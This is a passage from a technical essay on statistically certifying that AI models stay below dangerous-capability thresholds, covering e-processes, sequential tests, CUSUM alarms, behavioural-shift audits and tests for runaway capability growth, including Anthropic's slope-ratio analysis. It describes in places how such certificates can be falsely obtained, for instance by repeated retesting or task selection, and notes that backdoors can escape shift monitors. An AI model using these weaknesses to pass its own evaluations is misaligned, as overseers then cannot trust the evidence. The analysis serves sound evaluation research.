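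However, the extra noise has to widen the confidence bound. In METR's SIMEX correction, a larger noise estimate lowers a strong AI model's corrected 50 per cent horizon. Doubling the assumed noise variance would reduce the corrected horizon of Opus 4.6 from 7 hours 38 minutes to about 4 hours 50 minutes (own calculation), which would make a certificate easier to get.

A wider bound also does not compensate for a curve that is consistently wrong in one direction. In the example where the estimate is half what it should be, doubling the assumed variance reduces the chance of a false certificate from 62 to 36 per cent. With four times as many tasks and the variance still doubled, the chance rises to 94 per cent, because the bound narrows while the error stays the same (own arithmetic). Covering such an error requires an allowance that does not shrink as the log grows.

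## Testing repeatedly as new results arrive

A test that limits false certificates to 5 per cent does so for a single use. Suppose a model's true success rate is exactly at the threshold, and its developer runs a new test every month and releases the model as soon as one test gives a certificate. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false certificate, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 per cent, within six months and 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent, within a year. (Where the text names no source, the calculations in this section are own arithmetic and assume independent, correctly scored trials.)

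Adding new trials to one growing log and retesting still raises the false-certificate rate. Extending the 59-trial test twice raised it to 9.3 per cent, and checking more often raises it further. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that evaluators who keep checking an ordinary p-value are certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, warns that testing a deployed system every day at the 5 per cent level will almost certainly produce a false alarm within a year.

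Evaluators who plan exactly twelve monthly tests can use Bonferroni's correction. Each test then needs 107 clean trials instead of 59, and the correction leaves no allowance for error in a thirteenth test. Clinical researchers have more efficient designs, called group sequential tests, but these also need a small number of analyses planned in advance. Lindon, who works at Netflix, considers them a poor fit for software updates, which engineers release to a few devices first and monitor in real time so that they can stop the release at the first sign of trouble.

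### Building an e-process for the danger null

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that stays valid no matter how often evaluators check it. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistical practice, explains the idea as a bet against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the null is true. The bettor starts with a stake of 1 and reinvests everything at each step. Nobody can expect to profit from a fair game, so large winnings are evidence that the null is false.

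Take the danger null that the success rate p is at least 5 per cent, and bet on the alternative that it is 1 per cent. After each trial, evaluators multiply the evidence E, which starts at 1, by the probability of the result under the alternative divided by its probability at the threshold:

- if the model fails, by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042
- if the model succeeds, by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.

They certify the model when E reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the significance level of 5 per cent.

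To show that the game is fair, take the average of the two factors, weighted by how often each occurs:

expected factor = 0.2p + (0.99/0.95)(1 − p) ≈ 1.042 − 0.842p.

At p = 0.05 this is 0.01 + 0.99 = 1. It falls as p rises, so it is at most 1 for every success rate in the danger null. The expected value of E therefore never exceeds 1 for a dangerous model, whether evaluators stop after a fixed number of trials or decide when to stop by looking at the results.

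Ville's inequality, from 1939, turns this into a limit on false certificates. If the null is true, then for any significance level α

P(E ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

Suppose evaluators stop as soon as E reaches 20, and let c be the chance that this ever happens. Those cases alone contribute at least 20c to the expected value of E, which cannot exceed 1, so c is at most 1/20.

The limit is nearly exact here. A model with a true success rate of 5 per cent has a 4.8 to 5.0 per cent chance of ever getting a certificate, even if testing never ends. At a true rate of 10 per cent, the chance is about 0.05 per cent. A developer can retest as often as it likes, provided every trial goes into the same E.

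### The price of checking at any time

A model that never succeeds gets its certificate after 73 trials, compared with 59 for the fixed test. One success divides E by five, and it takes about 39 more failures to offset that, so a model that succeeds once gets its certificate after 113 trials.

| Trials so far | Successes allowed at that point | Chance of a certificate by then, true rate 1% | Chance of a certificate by then, true rate 5% |
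|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | 0 | 48% | 2.4% |
| 113 | 1 | 72% | 3.5% |
| 153 | 2 | 84% | 4.1% |
| 193 | 3 | 90% | 4.5% |
| No limit | – | 100% | 4.8–5.0% |

For a given number of trials, the fixed tests do somewhat better than the e-process. The test that allows two successes in 124 trials gave a model with a 1 per cent success rate an 87 per cent chance of a certificate. But if a fixed test ends without a certificate, evaluators cannot simply run more trials. The e-process lets them continue, and the same model gets its certificate after about 122 trials on average.

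The choice of alternative affects power but not validity. According to *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), a paper comparing measures of evidence, a valid e-process can have no power if it is badly set up. With an alternative of 1 per cent, E tends to grow only if the true rate is below about 2.5 per cent. A model with a true rate of 3 per cent has only a 49 per cent chance of ever getting a certificate, even though its rate is below the threshold.

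Evaluators can reduce this problem by splitting the stake. If they put half on an alternative of 1 per cent and half on 2.5 per cent, the total is still a valid e-process, because the average of two fair games is fair. A clean run then takes 84 trials instead of 73, but a model at 3 per cent is now certain to get a certificate eventually. That may take more than 800 trials. Evaluators can instead estimate the alternative from the results so far and update it after each trial, as Zhou and colleagues do. This is valid as long as the estimate used for a trial does not depend on that trial's result.

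### Running an alarm beside the certificate

An E that stays low does not show that a model is dangerous. To raise an alarm, evaluators need a second e-process that tests the safety null that p is below 5 per cent. If they bet on an alternative of 20 per cent, each success multiplies the second e-process by 0.20/0.05, or 4, and each failure by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. The expected factor is again exactly 1 at the threshold and lower for safer models.

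Three successes in a row are enough to trigger an alarm at a threshold of 20. If there are failures in between, the third success must come by trial 9, the fourth by trial 18 or the fifth by trial 27. A model with a true success rate of 20 per cent triggers the alarm after about 25 trials on average.

The log now gives one of three verdicts at any moment. For example, after 60 trials with one success, the evidence against the danger null is 2.3 and that against the safety null is far below 1, so the verdict is undecided. If the next 53 trials are all failures, the verdict becomes a certificate. For models with true success rates between roughly 2.5 and 11 per cent, the verdict will often stay undecided however long testing lasts, because both measures of evidence tend to shrink.

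Running two tests does not double the risk of error, because exactly one of the danger null and the safety null is true, so only one of the two verdicts can be wrong. Zhou and colleagues prove the same for their own pair of e-processes, which they designed for audits where people choose each test case based on earlier results. Such audits often have only 10 to 50 cases.

Zhou and colleagues audit AI systems for failure modes, meaning sizeable groups of inputs on which a system scores below a set standard. They test two null hypotheses. The first is that no such group exists, and the second is that the auditor's strategy will find one within a stated budget of cases. The system fails the audit if the test rejects the first null and passes if it rejects the second. If it rejects neither, the result is inconclusive. They also prove that no valid test can usefully reject the second null before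 the budget is spent, because the auditor might still find a failure mode in the remaining cases.

In simulations based on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Zhou and colleagues planted a weakness in chemistry. An auditor who knew where it was could demonstrate it with 15 to 25 cases. An automated auditor that learned from each answer needed more cases, but did much better than auditors who fixed their sampling plans beforehand. Those auditors often passed the flawed system. Their passes were mathematically correct, since the system had survived those particular audits, but Zhou and colleagues warn that readers could mistake them for evidence of general robustness.

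They then audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88 per cent of the time overall, but only 58 per cent in its worst category. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories with no advance information about which they were.

For dangerous capabilities, the equivalent of a failure mode is a kind of task on which the model succeeds too often. A certificate from an adaptive search then shows only that this red team, with this budget, found no such tasks. It is stronger evidence that no such tasks exist if the evaluators can show that the team usually finds capabilities known to exist.

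### Wald's test and confidence sequences

The e-process for the danger null is closely related to the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. Wald's test multiplies the same factors but has two stopping levels. His approximate formulas give levels of 16 and 0.21 for a 5 per cent chance of a false certificate and a 20 per cent chance of failing to certify a safe model. A run with no successes reaches the upper level after 68 trials, while a success in either of the first two trials takes E below the lower level and ends the test without a certificate.

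Sequential tests such as Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's save many trials by stopping early on models that are unlikely to pass. But an upper level of 16 guarantees only that false certificates stay below 6.25 per cent, so evaluators who need a 5 per cent guarantee should use 20. The test must also end once E falls below the lower level, because starting again at E = 1 amounts to repeated testing.

The corresponding tool for estimates is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one after each trial, constructed so that with 95 per cent probability all of them contain the true value. Evaluators run an e-process against each possible success rate and keep the rates not yet rejected. If they spread their bets evenly over all alternatives, the upper limit after 100 trials without a success is 7.3 per cent, compared with an exact bound of 3.0 per cent for a test planned to have 100 trials. The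 limit is higher because it allows evaluators to stop at any time and does not require them to have chosen an alternative.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, try to estimate a new model's average score on a fixed benchmark with fewer questions by choosing which ones to ask. They use the records of older models to predict which questions the new one will get right, then choose questions that should quickly rule out the values at both ends of the current interval. If the predictions are poor, the intervals shrink more slowly but remain valid.

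On some of the synthetic datasets, picking questions uniformly at random worked better than choosing them adaptively. One reason is that when an adaptive rule almost never selects certain questions, the test has to use cautious bets, because an unexpected answer to one of those questions would carry great weight. In a capability test, random selection also prevents anyone from steering the sample towards tasks the model is bad at.

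### When the developer updates the model

All of this assumes that the evaluators are testing one model. Suppose they run 60 clean trials, which brings E to 11.9, and the developer then replaces the model with a version whose true success rate is exactly 5 per cent. If they keep the old evidence, which is valid only for the earlier model, 13 more clean trials are enough for a certificate, and the new version has about a 58 per cent chance of eventually getting one.

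The simplest remedy is to reset E to 1 for each new version. Any change that could affect the result counts as a new version, including better tools or a longer time limit. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), a paper on when a language model should answer or abstain, similarly starts a new e-process against an "unsafe null" in each period.

Evaluators can still use the old log to choose their new bets. If the previous version almost never succeeded, they might choose an alternative of 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent. A run with no successes then leads to a certificate after only 60 trials. This bet is riskier, though, because a single success delays the certificate to 139 trials. If the update has made the model more capable, the evaluators lose their bet, but the limit on false certificates still holds.

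Restarting the test for each version brings back the problem of repeated testing, now across versions. If a developer releases twelve versions in a year, all exactly at the threshold, and tests each at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false certificate is again about 46 per cent. To keep that overall chance at 5 per cent, evaluators can raise the level for a certificate from 20 to 240, which requires 133 clean trials per version.

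Testers who do not know how many versions there will be can give version j a share of 1/(j(j + 1)) of the 5 per cent. These shares never add up to more than one, however long the series continues. The first version would then need 90 clean trials and the twelfth 196. Farran uses the same weights to spread bets over the possible dates of a change.

### How quickly an alarm can detect a rise

Old clean results also delay the alarm. After 200 clean trials, the second e-process is so low that it would reach 20 only after 27 successes in a row, compared with three for a new e-process. Evaluators cannot know when to restart if the model can change without their knowledge, for example because the developer updates a service that outsiders test over the internet.

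CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a classical method for this situation. It uses the same factors as the alarm, but never carries a value below 1 into the next trial:

Mₙ = Lₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1),

where Lₙ is the factor for trial n. However long the clean run before a change, it cannot count against the new evidence. The drawback is that CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, since random runs of successes happen if one waits long enough. Statisticians therefore judge it by two averages, the time to a false alarm and the delay in detecting a real change.

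*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends CUSUM to any factor whose expected value, given the earlier results, is at most 1 before the change. Evaluators therefore don't need to know the exact distribution of the scores, which is useful for tasks with partial credit. If they raise an alarm when M reaches a level A, the average time to a false alarm is at least A trials. The average delay in detecting a real change grows only with the logarithm of A.

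If a model's success rate rises from 5 per cent or less to 20 per cent, and evaluators use the earlier factors of 4 and 0.84, the logarithm of M grows by about 0.14 per trial on average after the rise. The delay before the alarm is then roughly the logarithm of the alarm level divided by 0.14.

| Alarm level | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay in detecting a rise to 20% |
|---|---|---|
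| 1,000 | at least 1,000 trials | about 50 trials |
| 10,000 | at least 10,000 trials | about 66 trials |

At 100 trials a month, the test at the lower level gives at most one false alarm every ten months on average and detects the rise in about two weeks. The guarantee is very conservative here. If the rate before the change is exactly 5 per cent, the average time to a false alarm at a level of 1,000 is about 19,000 trials. Evaluators who were sure of that rate could lower the level to about 55 and detect the rise in under 30 trials. Shin and colleagues caution that adjusting the level this way requires good knowledge of the process before the change.

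A monitor can also limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, as Farran's does. But Shin and colleagues explain that the delay in detecting a change then grows with the time that has passed before the change.

The absence of a CUSUM alarm does not certify that a model is safe. CUSUM's null hypothesis is that the model is safe, so a lack of alarms has the same weakness as any other failure to find danger. With these factors, M tends to grow only if the success rate exceeds about 11 per cent, so a rise from 1 to 8 per cent could go unnoticed for a very long time even though it crosses the threshold. After a known update, the certificate should lapse, and the new version should be certified separately.

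*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an alarm for unannounced changes in a model's behaviour. An auditor gives the same prompts to a reference model and the current one, and scores both answers for some behaviour, such as toxicity. A small neural network, trained on the earlier prompts, bets on how the two sets of scores will differ. If nothing has changed, the bets have no expected profit. The auditor can also set a tolerance so that small differences do not trigger the alarm.

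The researchers removed the safety training from three open models and made ten altered versions of each. For one of them, Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80 per cent of the time within 2,000 samples. False alarms stayed below 4 per cent. In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3 on ordinary tasks unrelated to toxicity, and all five resulting models became more toxic. One was more toxic than a model that other developers had deliberately made less likely to refuse requests. This is a good reason not to carry over a certificate after an update that looks harmless.

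However, to carry over a certificate, evaluators would have to reject the null hypothesis that behaviour has changed by more than the tolerance. A test that raises no alarm does not do this. Richter and colleagues also say their test is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which make a model misbehave only on particular inputs. A new ability to carry out one kind of attack could be just as isolated.

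### What the guarantees still assume

Ville's inequality requires that a dangerous model have at least a 5 per cent chance of success on the next trial, whatever has happened so far. Trials can meet this condition without being independent, but repeated attempts at the same task break it. Suppose a model at the threshold makes eight attempts at each task and, as in the earlier example, the correlation between attempts is 0.5. After one failure, its chance of success on the next attempt at that task is only 2.5 per cent, and after seven it is 0.6 per cent. The expected factor is then above 1, so E tends to grow even though the model is dangerous. Such a model would have a 27 per cent chance of failing 73 trials in a row, compared with 2.4 per cent if the trials were independent. Evaluators can avoid this by counting all eight attempts at a task as one trial, which the model passes if any attempt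 succeeds.

Choosing tasks as the test proceeds can break the same condition. If evaluators can pick the next task, the condition holds only if a dangerous model has at least a 5 per cent chance of success on every task they might pick. Otherwise a developer could keep choosing tasks that its model cannot do. Drawing tasks at random from a list fixed beforehand avoids this problem.

Scoring errors need the same allowance as in a fixed test. If a grader catches only 60 per cent of successes, the factors must use 3 per cent in place of the 5 per cent threshold and 0.6 per cent as the alternative. With no recorded successes, the test then takes 123 trials instead of 73. Every trial must also count. Discarding a trial after seeing its result, perhaps because a success "looked like a fluke", invalidates the test's error guarantee.

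Evaluators can also use bets to check some of their assumptions. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) monitor whether an autonomous agent's surroundings still behave as its designers assumed. The designers give a range of probabilities for each outcome instead of a single value, and a bet is fair only if it has no expected profit anywhere in that range.

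In one example, an agent that tries to step right should succeed between 65 and 85 per cent of the time. A bet that multiplies the stake by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure is fair, because even at 85 per cent the expected factor is 0.995. If wind from behind raises the true rate to 95 per cent, the stake reaches 20 times its starting value after about 67 attempts.

Kurečka and colleagues tested their monitors on 925 cases in 23 simulated environments. Their preferred design, which averages many betting strategies, detected mismatches much sooner than existing monitors. It also missed fewer of them when it could use extra information, such as the agent's position. Evaluators of AI models could bet in the same way against their assumption that repeated attempts are independent, but this works only if the log contains some successes.

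## Tests for accelerating capability growth

A certificate is good only until the next test, and how long evaluators can wait before testing again depends on how fast capability is growing. If AI systems take over part of the research that produces their successors, the growth itself may speed up. Jafari and colleagues propose a regression to detect this, and Anthropic has compared recent with earlier growth in its release decisions since April 2026. (Where the text names no source, the calculations in this section are own arithmetic.)

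### How feedback can make growth run away

Jafari and colleagues measure feedback by its elasticity p, the percentage change in the speed of capability growth that goes with a 1 per cent change in capability. If I is capability and İ is the speed at which it grows,

p = d log İ / d log I.

Suppose that İ = aIᵖ, where a is a positive constant. If p is 1, growth is proportional to capability, which makes it exponential, and every doubling takes equally long. If p is 1.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before, and even an endless series of such doublings takes only a finite time. Solving the equation for p above 1 gives

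I(t) = [I₀^(1 − p) − a(p − 1)t]^(−1/(p − 1)),

where I₀ is the starting capability. The bracket shrinks to zero at the time I₀^(1 − p) / (a(p − 1)), when capability becomes infinite. Jafari and colleagues call this a singularity. They prove that it must happen if growth stays at or above such a curve for good, and that it cannot happen if p is at most 1 and a stays within a fixed limit.

The table follows three systems that start with a capability of 1 and grow at first by 10 per cent a month.

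| Elasticity | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 40 months | After 50 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 9 | 12 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 11 | 55 | 148 |
| 1.2 | 3.9 | 26 | 3,125 | infinite |

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the last row means that growth keeps speeding up until something outside the equation stops it. This is hard to anticipate because after a year the runaway path is only 19 per cent ahead of the exponential one, as the first column shows.

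An elasticity of 1 or less also does not prove that a system is safe. The exponential path eventually passes every threshold, and in this example it grows 148-fold in about four years. An elasticity test can help evaluators decide how soon to test again, but it cannot replace a test of capability.

### One regression, two rules

To estimate p, evaluators take the readings in a moving time window, compute the growth between successive readings, and plot the logarithm of growth against the logarithm of capability. The estimate is the slope of the best-fitting straight line. Its standard error allows for uneven scatter and for correlation between neighbouring readings.

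Jafari and colleagues give two contradictory rules for interpreting the result. The first lets evaluators rule out a singularity if the upper confidence limit on the elasticity is at most 1, which means rejecting a danger null about elasticity instead of capability. (The paper states this rule for an elasticity added up from separate estimates for algorithms, computing power, data and energy, but the same logic applies to the regression.) The second has evaluators test the null hypothesis that the elasticity is at most 1. Failing to reject it "on a sustained horizon" also counts as a certificate if a check on physical limits succeeds. This is a safety null, so evaluators can easily fail to reject it when the log is short or noisy.

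The paper's own variance formula shows how much the choice matters. The squared standard error of the slope is about

σ² / (mτ²),

where σ² is the variance of log growth, τ² is the variance of log capability and m is the effective number of readings. Take 24 monthly readings that are as good as independent, with σ² = 0.09 and τ² = 0.04. This describes a log in which capability roughly doubles over the two years and monthly growth typically differs from its average by about 30 per cent. The standard error is then 0.31. At the 5 per cent level, the first rule gives a certificate if the estimated elasticity is below 0.50, and the second if it is below 1.50.

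| True elasticity | Certified because the upper limit is at most 1 | Certified because the test did not find more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 49% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 1.2 | 1% | 84% |
| 1.5 | under 0.1% | 50% |
| 2 | under 0.1% | 5% |

The second rule certifies a system with an elasticity of 1.2, which is on course for runaway growth, 84 per cent of the time. The first rule certifies that system about 1 per cent of the time, but it certifies a system with a safe elasticity of 0.5 only half the time.

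The 84 per cent figure depends somewhat on how one reads the formula. Jafari and colleagues define σ² as the total variance of log growth, whereas the textbook formula uses only the variance around the fitted line. If 0.09 is the total and the elasticity is 1.2, the variance around the line is about 0.03, and the second rule gives a certificate 71 per cent of the time, which is still far too often.

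Collecting more data is a slow remedy. Jafari and colleagues give the number of readings that the second rule needs to detect an elasticity of 1 + δ as

m ≥ (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / (δ²τ²),

where z₁ is 1.645 for a 5 per cent significance level and z₂ is 0.84 for 80 per cent power. For an elasticity of 1.2, this comes to 348 effective readings, or 29 years of monthly data. The first rule needs the same number to certify an elasticity of 0.8 with 80 per cent power, and 56 readings for an elasticity of 0.5. A longer log in which capability has grown further has a larger τ², which reduces these numbers. But a regression over many years assumes that the elasticity stayed the same throughout, and a monitor looking for the start of a feedback loop expects it to change.

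Jafari and colleagues also ask evaluators to repeat the analysis on two separate families of benchmarks and investigate any disagreement. This is sensible, but with so few readings the check would seldom detect a real difference. Two independent estimates, each with a standard error of 0.31, can differ by 0.85 without the difference being statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

### A ceiling fitted to the growth it should limit

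The check on physical limits is meant to make up for the weakness of the second rule. It starts from a data centre's usable power and temperature, which together limit how many bits the machines can erase each second, because physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. Evaluators compare this limit with the rates at which the machines can move data in and out and read their memory. They take the smallest of the three and multiply it by the largest gain in capability that processing one bit can bring. The result, φ, is a ceiling on the speed of improvement. Jafari and colleagues then require that

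İ ≤ Φ(I) × φ,

where Φ describes how the gain from a given amount of processing depends on capability. If Φ grows no faster than in proportion to capability, and φ stays finite, a singularity is impossible.

The mathematics is sound, but evaluators have no independent way to find Φ. Under the paper's method, they estimate it by dividing the observed growth by φ and regressing the result on capability. They then check that growth stays below Φ × φ, but that curve was fitted to the same growth, so it accelerates whenever growth does. Applied literally, the check would also fail in about half of all months, because a regression line runs through the middle of the points.

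Nor does it matter how much capability one bit can bring, which is the number that should connect physics to AI progress. If evaluators double it, φ doubles, the fitted Φ halves and the product stays the same. When a data centre's power and bandwidth are constant, the check therefore asks the same question as the regression, namely whether growth rises faster than in proportion to capability. (Anyone who implements it should also know that the printed decision rule divides by φ where the derivation multiplies. Another passage in the paper calls that form a typographical error.)

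A second check tests the null hypothesis that computing power has grown no faster with investment than bandwidth, memory and power would allow. Jafari and colleagues treat a failure to reject this as showing, "with probability at least 1 − α", that the physical limits hold, but a significance level does not give the probability that a hypothesis is true.

### Growth computed from noisy readings

Evaluators estimate the speed of growth by subtracting each capability reading from the next, so an error in a reading affects both variables in the regression.

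Suppose each reading has an independent error of 3 per cent and capability grows by 10 per cent between readings. If one reading is 1 per cent too high, measured growth is about 11 per cent before it and about 9 per cent after it. If evaluators plot each growth figure against the later of its two readings, the slope is too steep, because an error that raises the reading also raises the growth figure. If they use the earlier reading, the slope is too shallow, because an error that raises the reading lowers the growth figure.

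Let s² be the variance of the error and g the growth per step. To first order, the fitted slope is

(pτ² ± s²/g) / (τ² + s²),

with a plus sign for the later reading and a minus sign for the earlier one. With s = 0.03, g = 0.1 and τ² again 0.04, a true elasticity of 1.2 becomes about 1.39 or 0.95. In the second case, a dangerous elasticity appears safe. More data would not correct this, and a long enough log would eventually pass even the stricter rule.

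Jafari and colleagues pair each growth figure with the later reading, which biases their test towards raising an alarm: a true elasticity of exactly 1 appears as about 1.2. This errs on the side of caution, but nothing in the paper suggests that it is deliberate. They warn only about attenuation, the flattening of the slope caused by noise in the explanatory variable. Correcting for that alone would make the estimated slope even steeper.

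There are two simple remedies. Evaluators can plot growth against the average of the two readings. The two errors then cancel if they are equally large, and an elasticity of 1.2 appears as 1.19. Or they can measure growth with half of their benchmarks and capability with the other half, so that the errors in the two variables are unrelated. Only attenuation remains, which lowers the slope to 1.17.

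Neither remedy helps when noise is as large as the growth. In the log where capability doubles over two years, it grows by about 3 per cent a month. With an error of 3 per cent in each reading, measured growth would be negative in about a quarter of all months, and its logarithm would be undefined. If evaluators drop those months, the remaining ones will tend to overstate growth. To hold the scatter in measured growth to the 30 per cent assumed earlier, they would need readings accurate to about 0.6 per cent. The error rates in the table therefore make the method look more reliable than it is.

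### The verdict depends on the scale

Adding a constant b to every capability reading does not change the speed of growth, but it does change what counts as a 1 per cent increase in capability. The elasticity becomes

p × (I + b) / I.

Adding 50 points to every capability score would raise the elasticity of a system with a capability of 50 from 0.8 to 1.6. Jafari and colleagues, however, claim that elasticities do not depend on how evaluators weight the benchmarks or rescale their losses.

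Their choice to set capability to zero on a reference date shows the problem. The runaway path in the first table has an elasticity of 1.2. If we subtract the starting value of 1 from every reading, then even with perfect measurements the elasticity starts at zero and stays below 1 until capability reaches six times its starting value on the original scale, which takes 15 months.

The index they recommend also has an upper limit, because it compares a model's loss on each benchmark with the lowest achievable loss. It reaches that limit when every loss is at its minimum, so it can never show a singularity in which capability becomes infinite, whatever the AI system can do. Growth in the index has to slow as models approach the minimum, which makes the test more likely to give a certificate just when the benchmarks stop measuring progress.

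Time horizons and capability indices can also lead to different verdicts on the same models. If a time horizon doubles every four months, it grows in proportion to its length, so its elasticity is exactly 1. An index that rises by five points with each doubling grows at a constant speed, so its elasticity is 0. With the standard error from the earlier example, the stricter rule would give a certificate 5 per cent of the time on the first scale and 95 per cent on the second.

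Jafari and colleagues are right that a true singularity does not depend on where the scale has its zero, because (I + b)/I approaches 1 as capability grows without limit, whatever the value of b. But their theorems need a condition that holds at all levels of capability, and a log covers only the levels that models have reached so far. Any finite log is compatible both with capability that later grows without limit and with capability that later levels off. The paper also omits its theorems on robustness, so it does not show how much error in the model or the data its certificate could tolerate. Evaluators could certify from such a log, at most, that growth did not speed up by more than a stated amount during the period they observed.

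### Anthropic's slope ratio

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too capable at cyberattacks for general release. Anthropic tries to answer that smaller question in the model's *System Card* (2026), which introduces a comparison of recent capability growth with earlier growth.

The comparison uses a version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The index relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that puts test takers' ability and question difficulty on one scale. Here, the test takers are AI models and the questions are benchmarks. Models do not all have to take the same benchmarks, because a good score on a hard benchmark counts for more than the same score on an easy one. Anthropic fitted the scale to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Its scores are not directly comparable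 with Epoch AI's.

To find the trend, Anthropic uses only its own models, takes each model's best score in any configuration, and leaves out models that did not set a new record. It then fits one straight line up to a chosen model, called the breakpoint, and another from that model on, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It does this with each of the three models before the latest release as the breakpoint.

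This ratio has a clear advantage over the elasticity because adding a constant to the index or changing its unit does not affect it. However, stretching the scale unevenly does affect it. For example, a time horizon that doubles every four months gains eight times as many hours in the second year as in the first, although the trend has not changed. The ratio is meaningful only on a scale where steady progress has so far been a straight line, and Anthropic reports that the earlier trend was steady.

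For Mythos Preview, the ratio of growth after the breakpoint to growth before it was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the breakpoint was placed. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, which was released two months before Mythos Preview.

A single jump would produce this kind of spread. Suppose capability grows by 15 points a year and one model scores 6 points above the trend. Growth up to that model is 3.4 times the usual rate if measured from two months before its release, twice the usual rate from five months before, and 1.4 times from a year before. The release date matters as much as the breakpoint. If the same model had appeared two months later with the same score, the first ratio would have been 1.7.

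Anthropic checked its analysis by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 per cent of the benchmarks, to obtain 95 per cent intervals for the scores. It also removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. In a "walk-forward" analysis, it refitted the index for each earlier release date using only the data available then. This tests whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears, which could happen if developers report benchmarks that suit their latest model.

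These checks handle the choice of benchmarks well, which Anthropic considers the greatest source of uncertainty. The interval for Mythos Preview was wide because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model. But every refit uses the same few models and release dates, so the intervals do not measure how much the ratio depends on when Anthropic happened to finish a model. Anthropic acknowledges that the size of the bend varied considerably under its checks.

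### Epoch AI's test and the choice of baseline

Anthropic modelled its two-line fit on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al.), the paper on which Epoch AI's index is based. Epoch AI ran a similar test on its index, which covers the leading models of all developers, and found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, a slope ratio of 1.9.

Including all developers makes a trend less sensitive to the timing of a single release, but it can hide an acceleration at one company, which is what Anthropic's policy is about. Both tests are prone to false alarms if analysts search for the date that gives the clearest bend, because a noisy straight line will always appear to bend somewhere. For a certificate, however, evaluators should use the breakpoint that gives the highest ratio.

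Epoch AI's result also shows how much a limit of "twice the earlier rate" depends on which earlier period is used. If the rate of progress after April 2024 doubled, it would be nearly four times the rate before that date. If a developer keeps moving its baseline forward, growth can accelerate repeatedly without doubling in any one comparison. A fixed baseline, such as the 2024 rate in OpenAI's threshold for AI research, avoids this.

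### Whether AI caused the bend

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met when AI doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic calls the slope ratio a "rule-out measure", reasoning that if overall progress has not accelerated, AI cannot have accelerated it. This reasoning holds only if the test would have detected a doubling and nothing else slowed progress at the same time. If AI assistance doubled a company's pace while a shortage of chips halved it, the slope ratio would be 1.

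With Mythos Preview, the measure did not rule acceleration out, so Anthropic had to argue that AI was not the cause. It gave four reasons:

- The people responsible for the advances said in interviews that the AI models available at the time had given them no significant help.
- The bend reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so it could show only what earlier models had contributed.
- Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress, partly because new ideas also need computing power to test them.
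- Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution turned out to be exaggerated when Anthropic looked into them.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic says this is the point it can least support publicly because the details are sensitive, though it gave some external reviewers more information. The timing is a good reason not to attribute the bend to Mythos Preview, but it does not justify certifying the model, because nobody had yet observed the model's effect on research.

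The argument from productivity depends on how much progress speeds up when researchers become more productive. In an informal survey, Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times that, or about a 40-fold gain. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates that a fourfold gain already makes progress about 1.75 times as fast. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain makes progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate, while on Greenblatt's a gain of about 5.6 times is enough to double the pace. If Greenblatt is right, the pace would double if the true productivity gain were only 40 per cent higher than staff reported, and an informal survey cannot exclude an error of that size.

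Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It relied mainly on the observation that, in daily use, the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. This is reasonable evidence against the first part of the threshold, that AI could replace the research staff. It is weaker evidence against the second part, that AI could double the pace of research, because AI could do so without replacing anyone. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because so much talent and computing power already go into improving models that only very broad or extreme abilities would make such a difference.

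### A single jump or a steeper trend

A single model above the trend may be a one-time jump, perhaps because the model is larger than its predecessors, or it may be the start of faster growth. Telling which requires results from later models.

Early results suggested a jump. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, also in April 2026, it fitted a straight line to the scores of its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above this line, about five months of progress at the earlier rate, but Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it. The slope ratio excluded Opus 4.7 because it scored lower than Mythos Preview. This is conservative for a certificate, because including Opus 4.7 would have made the later line less steep.

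Anthropic kept a section on the trend in its system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reported that Anthropic's internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". Failing to show acceleration is weaker than having evidence against it, and the words "sustained" and "AI-attributable" make the statement harder still to contradict with any measurement.

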